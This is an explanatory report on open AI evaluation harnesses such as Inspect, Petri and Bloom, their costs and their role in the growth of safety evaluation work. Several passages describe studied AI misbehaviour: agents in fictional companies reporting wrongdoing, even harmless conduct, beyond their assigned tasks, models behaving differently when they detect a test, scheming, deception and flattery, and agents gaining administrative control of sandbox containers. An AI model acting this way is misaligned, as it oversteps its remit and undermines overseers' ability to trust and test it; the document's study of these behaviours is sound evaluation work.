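# Open evaluation harnesses and the growth of AI safety evaluation work

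## What an evaluation harness is, and the claim about it

An AI safety evaluation tests what an AI model can do, or tends to do, to help judge whether it could cause harm. It consists of a defined set of tasks and a way of scoring them. Companies that develop models run these evaluations before a release. Universities, nonprofit groups and safety institutes also run them. Safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI, such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A benchmark is an evaluation published in a fixed form and used to compare models.

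An evaluation harness is reusable software for running evaluations. It sends tasks to the model, supplies any tools the model needs, marks the answers and keeps a log. Since 2021, several organisations have released their harnesses for free. Safety evaluation work grew quickly over the same years, and some researchers now complain that it crowds out other safety research. The free harnesses may have contributed to that growth.

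### Two small evaluations

The tutorial in the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* documentation includes a question-and-answer test of how well a model advises on computer security. One question is how to store passwords in a login database, and its target answer is strong hashing with a salt, using an algorithm such as Argon2 or bcrypt. The model replies in its own words, so a letter-by-letter comparison would fail many good answers. The scorer, the part of an evaluation that grades output, therefore uses a language model to judge whether the reply agrees with the target. The model under test grades its own answers unless the user names another grader, which a newcomer could easily miss.

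The same tutorial includes an agentic evaluation, in which the model uses tools over many steps. It is a capture-the-flag exercise, a format from hacking contests. The model has to find a secret string of text, the flag, somewhere on a Linux machine. It can run shell commands and Python code, and it repeats a cycle of reasoning, running a command and reading the result until it submits an answer. By default it gets three attempts and 30 messages. Scoring is simple because it only requires checking whether the submitted answer contains the flag. Setting up the machine is harder. The exercise runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment where the model can act without affecting outside systems, and somebody has to prepare that environment and the files in it.

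Both of these test ability. Harder capture-the-flag exercises serve as dangerous-capability evaluations, which test for abilities that could cause severe harm, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Someone testing ability wants to see the model's best performance, so they work on elicitation, which means drawing out that performance through prompts, tools and agent design. A low score after poor elicitation is weak evidence of what a more determined user could get from the model.

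A behavioural evaluation measures what a model tends to do when it could do otherwise. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, placed models as autonomous agents inside fictional companies, gave them routine jobs such as summarising documents, and hid evidence of wrongdoing in the files. Some models tried to report it, and how often they did so depended heavily on how much freedom their instructions gave them and on whether the company's leaders were complicit. Some models even tried to report harmless conduct, such as dumping clean water into the ocean. Unlike a capture-the-flag exercise, this kind of evaluation has no correct answer to check against, so somebody has to decide which behaviour counts as bad.

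Tests of tendency also have a problem of their own. As Anthropic notes, a model can often tell from artificial details that it is being tested, and its behavior is then weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. A more realistic setting might fix this, but elicitation does not.

### The harness and the evaluations that run on it

A harness need not contain any questions. In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) call theirs an "orchestration" library, meant to run any benchmark on any model. They decline to tell users which benchmarks matter, but they have firm views on how to run each one. AISI keeps its harness, Inspect, in a separate package from Inspect Evals, a community library of ready-made evaluations that run on Inspect. In *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, Abbas,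 Waggoner and Olive (2025) counted more than 70 evaluations in the library, and AISI's documentation now lists over 200.

A harness's download figures and user lists are weak evidence of how many new safety evaluations exist. A company that runs an old benchmark on its new model has used a harness without creating an evaluation, and not everything that runs on a harness is safety work. Abbas and colleagues sort their library into nine categories, including mathematics, coding and general knowledge, and only cybersecurity and safeguards are plainly about safety.

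Developers built shared harnesses partly to save labour and partly because results did not agree. Before a common library existed, each team tended to write its own code for a benchmark, and the versions differed in small ways. Biderman and colleagues cite a comparison of three implementations of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across 57 subjects, in which the scores differed widely and even the ranking of the models changed. In their own tests on a set of school science questions, the open model Mistral-7B scored about 50% with one common prompt layout and 72% with another. A shared harness gives everyone the same defaults. Biderman and colleagues also believe that common infrastructure will "massively" cut duplicated effort, but they do not estimate the hours saved.

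### The main open harnesses

EleutherAI, an open research group, published the first numbered version of its LM Evaluation Harness in September 2021 as *A framework for few-shot language model evaluation* (2021). "Few-shot" means that the prompt shows the model a few worked examples before the real question. EleutherAI says that the software has been used in hundreds of papers and inside dozens of organisations, including the chipmaker NVIDIA, and that it powered a popular public leaderboard of open models. It is still maintained, with version 0.4.12 released in May 2026 (Sutawika, Schoelkopf and colleagues, *EleutherAI/lm-evaluation-harness*, 2026).

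Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) developed Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM) for a different purpose. Bommasani, Zhang and colleagues proposed it because of a lack of transparency about language models, and they wanted results that policymakers and the public could use. The software therefore came with a chosen set of benchmarks and public leaderboards. It measures bias, toxicity and efficiency as well as accuracy, according to Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*. The Stanford team stopped active development on June 1, 2026. Under its *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers fix what they can, but the leaderboards will take no new evaluations, and the team warns that parts may break as outside companies change or withdraw their models.

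Neither tool was originally designed around agents. METR, a nonprofit that tests how well models carry out long tasks on their own, built Vivaria for these tests, with task environments for agents and a web interface for studying what they did. When METR (2024) compared Vivaria with Inspect in August of that year, both were under active development and did broadly similar things. On the *Vivaria* home page, METR now recommends Inspect for new projects and says it is winding down work on new Vivaria features and moving its own work to Inspect. METR has also built Hawk, which the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect Extensions* lists as a platform for running Inspect evaluations in the cloud.

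AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, released Inspect under an open-source licence on May 10, 2024. The UK government's press release, *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* (2024), promised to make it easier for "a wide range of groups" to develop evaluations, and named start-ups, academics, AI developers and other governments as intended users. Inspect handles both question-and-answer tests and agents in sandboxes. AISI now develops it with Meridian Labs, a nonprofit whose founder, JJ Allaire, created Inspect. Of the tools here, Inspect is the most visibly active in late 2026. The UK AI Security Institute's *Changelog* (2026) records eleven releases between October 6 and October 31. Other projects build on Inspect, including EvalSense, a toolkit for evaluating models in specialised domains. *EvalSense* (2026) contrasts Inspect's support for tools and agents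 with the LM Evaluation Harness's focus on standard benchmarks.

Older harnesses leave the user to supply the test, but Anthropic's Petri (October 2025) and Bloom (December 2025) help automate that step. With Petri, a researcher describes a situation in ordinary language, and an AI auditor acts it out with the target model and looks for many kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery. Bloom measures how often a single behaviour occurs across many generated scenarios, and *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) gives results on four behaviours for 16 models. *Petri 2.0* (Anthropic, 2026) added 70 scenarios in January. *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that the company passed development in May to the nonprofit that works on Inspect. The third version, released with the handover, connects Petri to Bloom.

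In 2021, a newcomer had little more than a library for multiple-choice benchmarks. By late 2026, much agentic and behavioural testing runs on one family of tools, centred on AISI and Meridian Labs.

### The claim in three links

The suspicion that free harnesses caused an excess of evaluation work is a causal story with three links:

1. Harnesses lowered entry costs, meaning the time and money a newcomer needs before getting a first usable result.
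2. Lower entry costs produced many more evaluation projects than there would otherwise have been.
3. That growth led to complaints of oversupply, which is the claim that further evaluation work is worth less than the same effort spent on other safety work.

The claim that harnesses lower the cost of evaluation work is one their makers put forward. The UK AI Security Institute, in *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* (June 2026), wrote that sharing its technical stack "lowers the barrier for others doing the same". Anthropic reported that its four Bloom evaluations took only a few days to conceive, refine and generate. Both were describing their own products, and Anthropic's announcement gave no matching figure for the same four evaluations built by hand. Good evidence would compare the hours and money needed to build the same evaluation with and without a harness, preferably by somebody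 new to the work. Reports from users who switched would be weaker but still useful. It would also help to know how much of the total cost was ever due to the software. The AISI announcement lists what a serious evaluation team needs besides Inspect, including a safe place to run unvetted code, a system for tracking and controlling the team's use of outside models, and computing power to host its own models. If those items account for most of the cost, or if most of the work lies in thinking of a good test, a free harness could be excellent and still leave the barrier to entry fairly high.

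It is harder to show that lower costs caused the growth. A rise in the number of projects after Inspect's release in May 2024 would be consistent with that claim, but money, government demand and recruitment could each produce the same rise. Better evidence would be a comparison with a similar field that had no free harness, or testimony from people who would not have started without one. Inspect also cannot explain growth that was under way before its release. Causation may even run the other way, since demand for evaluations plausibly came before both Inspect and Petri. AISI uses Inspect for many of its own evaluations, and Anthropic explained Petri by saying there were already more behaviours to check than people could test by hand.

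The critics' writing can help show whether the growth in evaluation work led to the complaints. If it did, the complaints should come after the growth and give the volume of work as a reason. A critic who thinks that evaluations are badly made, or that no test can show a model to be safe, might have written the same essay when there were only ten evaluations. "Too much" can also refer to something other than the number of evaluations.

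Each link can hold while another fails. Harnesses may have reduced the work mainly for groups that were already running evaluations. Apollo Research announced in *Apollo is adopting Inspect* that it would drop its own framework after a three-month trial, partly to avoid duplicating effort. But it had already run tens of thousands of samples on the old framework, and METR already had its own, Vivaria. Inspect may have saved both groups a lot of work, and they may run more evaluations as a result, but it did not bring either of them into the field. Growth could also have come mostly from grants and new jobs, in which case critics might be reacting to a real expansion that harnesses did little to cause. Or both could have contributed, with money bringing people in and the free software letting each of them finish more projects.

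Even if all three links held, the complaint could be mistaken, because a field can grow tenfold and still be too small for what people need from it. Whether there is an oversupply depends on what the next evaluation is worth compared with other safety work, and the history of the software does not settle that. The history does matter for deciding how to respond to an excess, if there is one. If grants are driving the growth, withholding support from harnesses would do little to reduce the number of evaluation projects, and would make the remaining ones slower and harder to compare.

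## Where the work in an evaluation project goes, and what a harness saves

How much work a harness saves depends on what its user would otherwise have to write. An evaluation using a list of questions with known answers might need only one short script, but an evaluation of an agent working in a sandbox needs a sizeable piece of software, most of which is unrelated to the researcher's question.

### The parts of an Inspect evaluation

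Suppose a researcher wants to know whether AI agents can break into small web applications, and plans a test of 30 tasks. In each task, the agent has to find a weakness in an application and use it to read a secret file.

An Inspect evaluation starts with a dataset, a table with one row, called a sample, per task. Each sample holds the instruction for the model and a target, which is either the right answer or guidance for grading. Inspect reads the table from common file formats and can attach files and a setup script to each sample. The harness saves very little here, because code that loads a table takes an afternoon to write and somebody still has to invent 30 applications, each with a different weakness.

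The solver produces the answer. In a question-and-answer test it can be a single call to the model, but here it is an agent loop like the one in the capture-the-flag exercise. On each turn, the program has to pass the conversation to the model, run whichever tool the model calls and add the output to the conversation. A programmer can write a first version in a day, but it takes longer to handle unusual cases, such as a command that never finishes or an agent that keeps spending money overnight. Inspect's built-in loop handles retries and submitting answers. According to the UK AI Security Institute, users can also cap the messages, time, dollars or tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) for each sample. They can replace the loop with an off-the-shelf coding agent such as Claude Code, which works inside the sandbox.

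A model can only use a tool if the program describes it in a format the model accepts. In Inspect, a tool is a short Python function with a description and a stated type for each input, and the harness passes these details to the model. Inspect includes ready-made tools for running shell commands and Python, editing text, searching the web and controlling a computer desktop. Without a harness, the team writes both the tools and their descriptions.

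The sandbox is harder to write safely. Each run of the web application test needs a fresh application and a separate machine for the agent to attack it from. According to UK AISI's *Sandboxing*, Inspect gives every sample its own container, an isolated environment on the host computer, and copies in the files for that task. The harness stays outside and sends commands in. UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* (August 2025) says AISI wrote its own sandboxing software because the existing options were too limited. Some ran Python code securely, for example, but gave the agent no access to files or the internet. The toolkit offers containers for ordinary work, a version for large clusters of computers, and full virtual machines for high-risk tests.

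Some of the remaining work is easy to overlook. Inspect's automatic container settings block the internet, but a custom configuration replaces those settings, including the block. The web application test needs a custom configuration because it has two machines that talk to each other. A newcomer who forgets to restrict the network would give a hacking agent access to the internet. UK AISI also warns that a capable model may gain full administrative control of its container, and leaves security updates to the user.

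When a scorer compares text, it usually has to extract the answer from the model's output and then compare it with the target. Either step can go wrong. UK AISI's *Log Viewer* gives the example of a scorer that treats "1,242" and "1242.00" as different numbers. The web application test avoids most of these problems because its scorer only has to look for the secret text. Inspect has ready-made scorers for finding text, for multiple choice and for grading by another model, but a team with an unusual way of marking still has to write its own.

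Even a multiple-choice benchmark can produce different scores depending on how it is implemented. In 2023, users of a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, noticed that its MMLU score for Meta's LLaMA 65B was far below the published figure. The leaderboard used EleutherAI's harness. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* (2023) compared three implementations of the benchmark. LLaMA 65B scored about 64% with the benchmark's original code and with HELM, but about 49% with EleutherAI's version. The original code checked which of the letters A to D had the highest probability under the model. HELM let the model produce any token and accepted only the correct letter. EleutherAI's version compared the probabilities of whole answers, including both the letter and the text. The prompts also differed slightly.

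Two of those three implementations came from well-known harnesses, so using a harness did not guarantee agreement with other people's results. But the staff had only a few implementations to compare. If each team had written its own, tracing the gap would have taken much longer.

The model interface connects the test to the models. Each provider has its own format for messages, tool requests and errors, so a team without a harness writes an adapter for each one and updates it when the provider changes something. Inspect supports more than 20 providers. To switch providers, a user changes the model name on the command line and supplies an access key.

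A test of 600 attempts at 20 minutes each takes 200 hours if the researcher runs them one at a time, but only ten hours if 20 run at once. But providers limit how fast a customer can send requests, and a program that ignores the limit will fail. UK AISI's *Model Concurrency* describes how Inspect starts with 20 simultaneous requests per model and raises the number, up to 100 by default, as long as the provider keeps up. Inspect cuts the number by a fifth when the provider refuses a request for exceeding the limit, but during an outage it retries without cutting the number, since sending fewer requests would not help. A hastily written script would probably treat both errors the same way, or stop. Inspect can also resume an interrupted batch of evaluations.

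Inspect logs each run and displays the log in a browser, where researchers can pick out failed samples and read what the agent did step by step. This can show that an application never started, or that the agent had the answer and the scorer missed it. UK AISI calls careful reading of these histories "critically important". A separate package uses a model to flag transcripts with refusals or broken environments, so people have less to read.

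### A budget for the 30-task test

The time needed to create the tasks in this example can be estimated from published figures. UK AISI's *Evals*, a catalogue of ready-made evaluations, includes ClassEval, a coding benchmark whose creators spent 500 person-hours on 100 tasks. At five hours per task, 30 tasks would take 150 hours, though web applications with hidden weaknesses could easily take longer. The other figures below are illustrative guesses for one competent programmer who is new to evaluation.

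| Work | From scratch (hours) | On Inspect (hours) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Learning the harness | 0 | 20 |
| Model interface | 30 | 2 |
| Agent loop and tools | 40 | 6 |
| Sandbox | 60 | 12 |
| Scorer | 20 | 8 |
| Parallel runs and recovery | 40 | 2 |
| Logs and viewer | 50 | 2 |
| **Software subtotal** | **240** | **52** |
| Writing and checking 30 tasks | 150 | 150 |
| Human baselines | 60 | 60 |
| Elicitation | 60 | 60 |
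| Reading transcripts and repairing tasks | 60 | 60 |
| Analysis and write-up | 40 | 40 |
| **Total** | **610** | **422** |

Model fees are an additional expense. Agents often succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so the researcher gives each of four models five attempts at each task, for a total of 600 runs. The model rereads the whole conversation at every step, so a 40-step run that adds 1,500 tokens per step uses about 1.2 million input tokens. At an assumed $1.50 per million input tokens, plus a little for the text the model writes, each run costs about $2 and the main experiment costs $1,200. If trial runs during development cost twice as much as the main experiment, the fees total $3,600, with or without a harness.

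At $60 an hour, the project costs about $40,200 from scratch and $28,900 on Inspect. The harness removes nearly 80% of the software work but only 28% of the total cost, because most of the hours go to other work.

The result depends heavily on the guess that writing the software takes 240 hours. An experienced engineer who could write it in 120 hours would save about a seventh of the total hours by using Inspect, while somebody who needed 480 hours would save half. For a simple question-and-answer test, the software might take two days to write from scratch, and learning Inspect could take as long as it saves on a first project.

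A harness could greatly reduce the work of trying out an evaluation, while only moderately reducing the work of finishing one. A newcomer needs a first usable result well before the full test is finished. Suppose the researcher tries the idea on five tasks, which take 25 hours to write. A from-scratch version could leave out the viewer and parallel runs for now, which brings the software down to 150 hours and the pilot to 175. On Inspect, the same pilot takes 77 hours, less than half as long. The researcher saves this time before knowing whether the idea is any good.

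A harness also makes repeat runs easier. When a new model comes out, the researcher can run all 30 tasks on it five times for about $300 in fees, plus the time to read the new transcripts. A team without a harness might first have to spend a couple of days writing an adapter, though the difference is smaller if the team already supports that provider.

A team that writes its own software can also reuse it, so its second project avoids most of the 240 hours whether or not the team uses Inspect. The team still has to maintain its code, work that a shared harness spreads over many users. A harness therefore saves the most time for people who have not yet built their own software.

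### The costs a harness leaves in place

Inventing valid tasks takes the most work. Inspect will run a task whether or not it is valid, so the researcher has to make sure that each application can be broken into, that there is no unintended shortcut, and that the solution isn't already on the internet, where the model may have learned it. Even then, the applications may be so much simpler than real ones that success on them is weak evidence that a model could carry out real attacks.

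Human baselines are results from people attempting the same tasks. Without them, a reader cannot tell whether a score of 40% means the agent is close to a professional or that most of the tasks were trivial. The 60 hours in the budget would let one skilled person spend an hour and a half on each task, with 15 hours left for recruitment and supervision. A serious study would use several people per task, and recruiting them could easily take more time than the harness saves.

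Elicitation may get more expensive as agents improve. In summer 2026, UK AISI reported in *More compute, more capability* that raising the usual caps on agents' computing use changed both their measured capability and how fast the most advanced models appeared to improve. A small computing budget may therefore mean poor elicitation. The rereading makes longer runs disproportionately expensive. In the example, doubling a run from 40 to 80 steps raises its fee from about $2 to almost $8.

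Larger organisations also need infrastructure around the harness. The Engineering Playbook from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) divides the technical side of evaluation into five layers: Evaluate, Isolate, Connect (managing calls to outside models), Run (the platform researchers work on) and Scale (hosting the largest open models). Inspect belongs to Evaluate, and its sandboxing tools help with Isolate. The researcher with 30 tasks can manage with those two layers, an ordinary computer and an account with a model provider. A government institute that runs thousands of long tests, some on dangerous abilities, needs all five. AISI says that teams have usually built the supporting infrastructure from scratch, and it offers the Playbook as a design that others can copy in whole or in part, with code where AISI has published it. An organisation that follows the design still has to pay for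 the machines and the engineers. The Playbook came out too late to explain any growth before the middle of 2026.

### When a project becomes worth starting

A simple economic rule connects these costs to the number of projects. A researcher starts a project if

**V > F + R**

where V is what the researcher expects to get out of it, F is the fixed cost of building the evaluation, and R is the cost of running it and reading the results. V can include a publication, a better chance of a job, or the satisfaction of making AI safer. All three are in dollars here to keep the arithmetic simple.

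In the example, Inspect lowers F by about $11,300 and leaves R roughly unchanged, so the total falls from $40,200 to $28,900. This changes the decision only for people who value the project between those two totals, for example at $35,000. The number of projects the harness adds depends on how many ideas are valued in that range. Nobody has measured this, so we can use the rule to predict that a harness will add projects, but not how many.

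The projects that go ahead only because a harness saves software work are worth less to the people who start them than the projects that would have gone ahead anyway. This partly supports the complaint about oversupply, because if researchers' rewards track the usefulness of their work, the extra projects are also less useful.

But V is the project's value to the researcher, which may be quite different from its value to society. Replicating an evaluation earns little credit but can be very useful to everyone who relies on the result. A flashy new benchmark may do a lot for its creator's career and little for safety. So a project just below the old threshold could be worth more to society than one far above it. A project that is less useful than average can also be worth doing, as long as its value exceeds that of the time and money it takes.

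The extra projects do not have to take time away from other safety work. Suppose ten projects would have gone ahead without a harness. At 610 hours each, they would take 6,100 hours. On Inspect, at 422 hours each, they would take 4,220. The 1,880 hours saved would be enough for four more projects, so the number of evaluations could rise by 40% while the total time spent on them fell. If the number rose by more than about 45%, evaluation work would take more time than before. Some of that time might come from people who were not working on AI safety, such as software engineers trying out the field in their evenings.

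Harnesses could still displace other safety research. If evaluations come to take less work and other kinds of safety research do not, someone undecided between the two has a new reason to choose evaluations. Whether that is a loss depends on what the person would otherwise have done and how well. Settling the question would take evidence about individual researchers' choices, or about the hours they spent on each kind of work, which a count of evaluation projects doesn't provide.

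### Evaluations that models help to write

Petri and Bloom, the two tools that Anthropic released in late 2025, do some of the work that an ordinary harness leaves to researchers. Both use AI models to create the test situations as well as to judge the results.

A researcher using Petri writes a seed instruction, a short description of a situation to explore. In one built-in seed, which Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* uses as an example, an AI auditor plays a user near the start of a manic episode and tries to get the target model to support irrational or destructive plans. The auditor makes a plan and talks to the target over many turns. It can write the target's standing instructions, invent tools and make up their output. It can also roll the conversation back to an earlier point and try a different approach. A judge model then scores the transcript on several kinds of behaviour. Researchers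 can also start from the built-in seeds, which now number more than 170 according to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*.

Anthropic compared using its Petri harness with building an alignment evaluation by hand. In both cases, the researcher starts with a hypothesis, designs scenarios and later revises them. Petri takes over most of the work in between, which is building the environment, running the models, analysing the transcripts and combining the results. Anthropic says testing a hypothesis this way takes "only minutes of hands-on effort". This is the developer's own estimate, and it leaves out the time needed to decide whether the results mean anything. Anthropic also says the most valuable uses combine the scores with careful reading of the transcripts.

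Bloom starts from a researcher's description of a single behaviour, along with any example transcripts and settings such as conversation length. An AI agent first works out what the description covers and how the behaviour might appear. It then writes detailed scenarios meant to bring the behaviour out. Another agent acts them out with the target model, playing the user and the tools. A judge then scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears. The main result is the share of transcripts that score at least 7. Bloom now also runs on top of Petri. Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom* explains that Bloom turns the description into seed instructions and scoring criteria, and Petri carries out the conversations.

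A harness makes large evaluations possible. For Bloom's first release, Gupta and colleagues ran 19,200 conversations, with three sets of 100 for each combination of four behaviours and 16 models. Each conversation used one model as the target and at least one other to write, act and judge, so model fees offset part of the saving in labour.

Gupta and colleagues also checked whether Bloom measures what it should. They gave models hidden instructions to behave in one of ten odd ways, such as flattering the user, and compared them with the same models without the instructions. Bloom could tell them apart in nine of the ten cases. In the tenth, self-promotion, the ordinary model promoted itself about as much as the instructed one. They also scored 40 transcripts by hand. The scores from the best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human scores, where 1 would be perfect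 agreement. The weakest judge in Anthropic's results had a correlation of only 0.23. A newcomer who picks a cheap judge without checking it could get nearly meaningless scores.

The choice of model to act out the scenarios also matters. In one test, a model had a hidden instruction to become more and more enthusiastic during the conversation. It scored about six points higher than the ordinary model when Claude Opus 4.1 ran the conversations, but only about one point higher when GPT-5 did. Somebody who used only GPT-5 might have concluded that the behaviour was barely present.

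Neither tool would replace the 30-task test. Gupta and colleagues say that Bloom is less suitable when the result has to be objectively correct, such as whether code works. Bloom's tools are simulated, so there is no real web application to break into. The savings apply mainly to behavioural evaluations, where a conversation can stand in for the environment. Anthropic says that Dish, an add-on to Petri, uses the standing instructions and surrounding software from a model's real deployment to make the test harder for the model to notice. The researcher needs access to both.

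### Coding agents

Coding agents, AI systems that write and run software, now make all the programming in an evaluation less work. A researcher can ask one to write the adapter, the agent loop or the scorer, and then check the result. The agent can also draft the vulnerable web applications, which an ordinary harness does not do.

Inspect's documentation comes in a version for language models, either as a short index or a full text of about 185,000 tokens. The UK AI Security Institute also recommends an add-on that teaches coding agents to monitor running evaluations and read their logs. With this help, a newcomer may need much less than the 20 hours budgeted for learning.

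AI agents can also design the evaluation. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken et al., 2025) describes an Anthropic agent that builds behavioural evaluations by itself, and reports that 88% of them measure what they are supposed to. Somebody still has to find the other 12%, because a faulty scorer produces a number just as a correct one does.

No published study seems to have timed evaluation projects with and without coding agents, so the size of the saving is another guess. Suppose coding agents cut the from-scratch software from 240 hours to 60, the Inspect version from 52 to 20, and task writing from 150 to 90 in both cases. The project then takes 370 hours without Inspect and 330 with it, so Inspect saves 40 hours for somebody who already has a coding agent, compared with 188 for somebody who doesn't.

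The real figure may be higher than 40, since homemade software needs upkeep and other researchers have less reason to trust it. A mistake in a homemade sandbox could also be dangerous. Still, the example shows why it is hard to credit a harness with reducing the work of an evaluation in 2026. When AISI released Inspect in May 2024, coding agents could not reliably do this kind of work, and Petri and Bloom did not exist. If a newcomer who started that summer found the software easy, the harness was probably the reason, but for someone starting now it could be any of these tools.

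## Reports from teams and newcomers who used a shared harness

The figures in the 30-task budget are mostly guesses, and accounts from people who have used Inspect offer a partial check on them. Few of these people recorded their hours, but their accounts describe what software they had before and why they started using Inspect. This helps distinguish projects the harness made possible from those it only made faster.

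### Apollo Research gives up its own framework

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models scheme against their users, had spent about a year on its own lightweight framework before trying Inspect. Its staff had several reasons to keep that framework. Unlike Inspect's code, theirs enforced strict rules about what kind of data each part accepts, which catches some mistakes early. A general tool might also be slower to debug than one built for Apollo's needs, and outside developers might take longer to add features. Apollo expected that moving its existing evaluations to Inspect could take weeks and would introduce new bugs.

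Besides avoiding duplicated work, Apollo wanted to make collaboration easier. Its staff had found it "quite painful" to convert evaluations into a partner's framework. If everyone used Inspect, teams could exchange evaluations directly and compare code. This benefit grows with the number of other users, so a team might sensibly switch to a shared harness even if it saves them no programming.

During the three-month trial, Apollo built evaluations on Inspect and ran them at scale. The staff ran into problems but thought they could all be fixed. They expected Inspect to gain features that would take Apollo months to build, including secure sandboxes for agents and tools for evaluations that look inside a model. Inspect's developers often answered difficult questions within minutes or hours and added many features the morning after Apollo asked for them. Apollo announced its switch to Inspect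 on November 13, 2024.

Spending weeks on migration to avoid months of development looks worthwhile, but both figures were forecasts. Apollo said it expected the migration to save at least as much time as it took. In June 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Apollo was building all its new evaluations on Inspect, so Apollo seems to have kept to its decision, though AISI gave no figure for the time saved. Apollo was also an unusually valuable user with needs close to AISI's own, so a student using Inspect probably shouldn't expect AISI to add a feature overnight.

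### METR checks whether the scores survive the move

METR built Vivaria in 2023, and it was ahead of Inspect in some ways. In August 2024, METR noted that Vivaria users could return to an earlier point in an agent's run, change the settings and continue from there. They could also cap an agent's time and spending, and have a person approve each action. Inspect was better at simple question-and-answer tests, and its users could send a log file to anyone, while Vivaria users had to share a server. The gap closed quickly, and by November Apollo was listing an approval mode among Inspect's attractions.

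METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) announced METR's move to Inspect and gave new estimates of how long a task AI agents can complete. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR ran five models on the same tasks with both Inspect and its previous harness.

| Model | Time horizon on Vivaria (minutes) | Time horizon on Inspect (minutes) |
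|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 |

The estimates are very uncertain, and neither harness consistently gave higher ones. But when METR compared success rates task by task, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better on Vivaria. METR's explanation is that these two models were somewhat sensitive to prompts and agent design, and performed slightly better with Vivaria's. On a newer set of tasks, the three models METR ran on both harnesses scored almost the same.

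A team with published results that switches to a shared harness therefore has to convert its code and check whether its old and new scores are still comparable. Newcomers have no old scores, so they can skip this check.

Apollo and METR both gave up working software of their own for a shared harness, which is stronger evidence of its value than praise. It suggests that a shared harness is worth having even for a team that has already built its own.

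### Governments and companies

Government safety institutes have tried testing with and without a common harness. In November 2024, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes ran a pilot test on two platforms, Inspect and Moonshot, partly to discuss how to make such tools work together. For the cybersecurity part of its next exercise, the network used Inspect alone. The UK ran 800 attempts at hacking tasks and 130,000 shorter prompts, and other members studied the logs with Inspect's viewer. The network's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reported that this "sped up review time". However, unlike in November, the members had also agreed on all their prompts beforehand, so Inspect may account for only part of the speedup.

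Free software did not lead every institute to run its own tests. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined the roles of ten institutes in the network's three published exercises. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya and Canada have no documented model runs in any of them, although Kenya built new tasks and tools on fraud, phishing and impersonation in the third exercise. The records don't show whether either country wanted to run models. Inspect was available to both, but Adan and colleagues point out that an evaluator also needs computing power, access to the models and lasting funding.

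The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used Inspect's built-in agent for the agentic tests in its evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI (2026) supplied two of those tests, including one based on 285 difficult capture-the-flag challenges. Because the harness provided the agent, CAISI could put its effort into the tasks, much like the researcher in the 30-task example.

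AI companies have used Inspect both to run existing tests and as a base for their own tools. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reports that the company used Inspect to run Cybench, a public set of 40 hacking challenges, and that Grok 4 solved 43% of them without guidance. This added a public result but no new evaluation. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits* reports that Anthropic built Petri on Inspect. Here the harness supported a new way of testing, though Anthropic could surely have written the underlying software itself.

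Hugging Face added Inspect as an engine inside its existing harness, Lighteval. *Adds inspectai*, Hugging Face's note on the code change, gives reasons that include handing off maintenance work, getting better logs and making tasks easier to add. The conversion takes time, and Hugging Face's *Evaluate your model with Inspect-AI* says that some tasks do not yet work with Inspect.

Smaller companies may use Inspect indirectly, through tools built on it. The AI chip company Groq built a free tool called OpenBench on Inspect, according to Groq's *openbench*. Rootly, whose software helps engineers deal with outages, then moved its own benchmark to OpenBench and reported that one line of code had replaced a complex setup. Rootly had already written the benchmark, so the move only made it easier to run. The benchmark measures how well models help engineers with their work, which is not closely related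 to AI safety.

Allaire's *Announcing Inspect Evals* reports that more than 50 people had contributed to Inspect by November 2024, six months after its release, including people from other safety institutes, leading AI companies and safety research groups. By June 2026 there were more than 240 contributors. Someone who made a one-line correction counts the same in these totals as someone who worked for months, and the totals give little indication of how many contributors were new to evaluations.

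Anthony Duong, one of the heavier contributors to Inspect, set out in *1 month full-time contributing software to Inspect* to test whether engineering for evaluations was a suitable career, and stayed for seven months. The maintainers of Inspect and its related projects accepted 56 of Duong's changes during that time. Inspect gave Duong a way into evaluation work, but not an easy one. Duong already maintained several open-source tools for AI safety research, and worked unpaid for five months while looking for longer-term funding.

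### First projects

A more typical newcomer was taking an AI safety course in December 2024 and learned of AISI's bounty programme for new evaluations two days before the deadline. *Getting started with model evaluations* (2024) describes installing Inspect and running its example without difficulty, thanks to good documentation. The run hit the model provider's usage limit after 100 samples, so the next attempt used five. The newcomer then reread the bounty instructions and found that the first stage asked for a design. The newcomer lacked "a good evaluation idea", and a guide from OpenAI helped more with that than Inspect's documentation did. At the end of the post, the newcomer still had more reading to do and had not yet produced an evaluation.

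The harness made the programming easy, but programming was not this person's main obstacle. The course and the bounty also gave them the reason to try.

A year later, 14 software engineers took part in a one-week project sprint run by BlueDot Impact, which teaches AI safety courses. In a post published by BlueDot, one of them describes building an evaluation of debate, in which two models argue for different answers and a weaker model picks the winner. It was the engineer's first AI safety project, and a simplified version worked by the end of the week. Inspect's ready-made parts helped, since a multiple-choice task can take fewer than ten lines of code. But the engineer found little documentation on basics such as how to read the model settings, and learned mostly by trial and error.

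This engineer could have studied debate without Inspect, because the original paper's code was public and cost about $35 to run. Moving the method to Inspect made it easier for other people to try it on different models.

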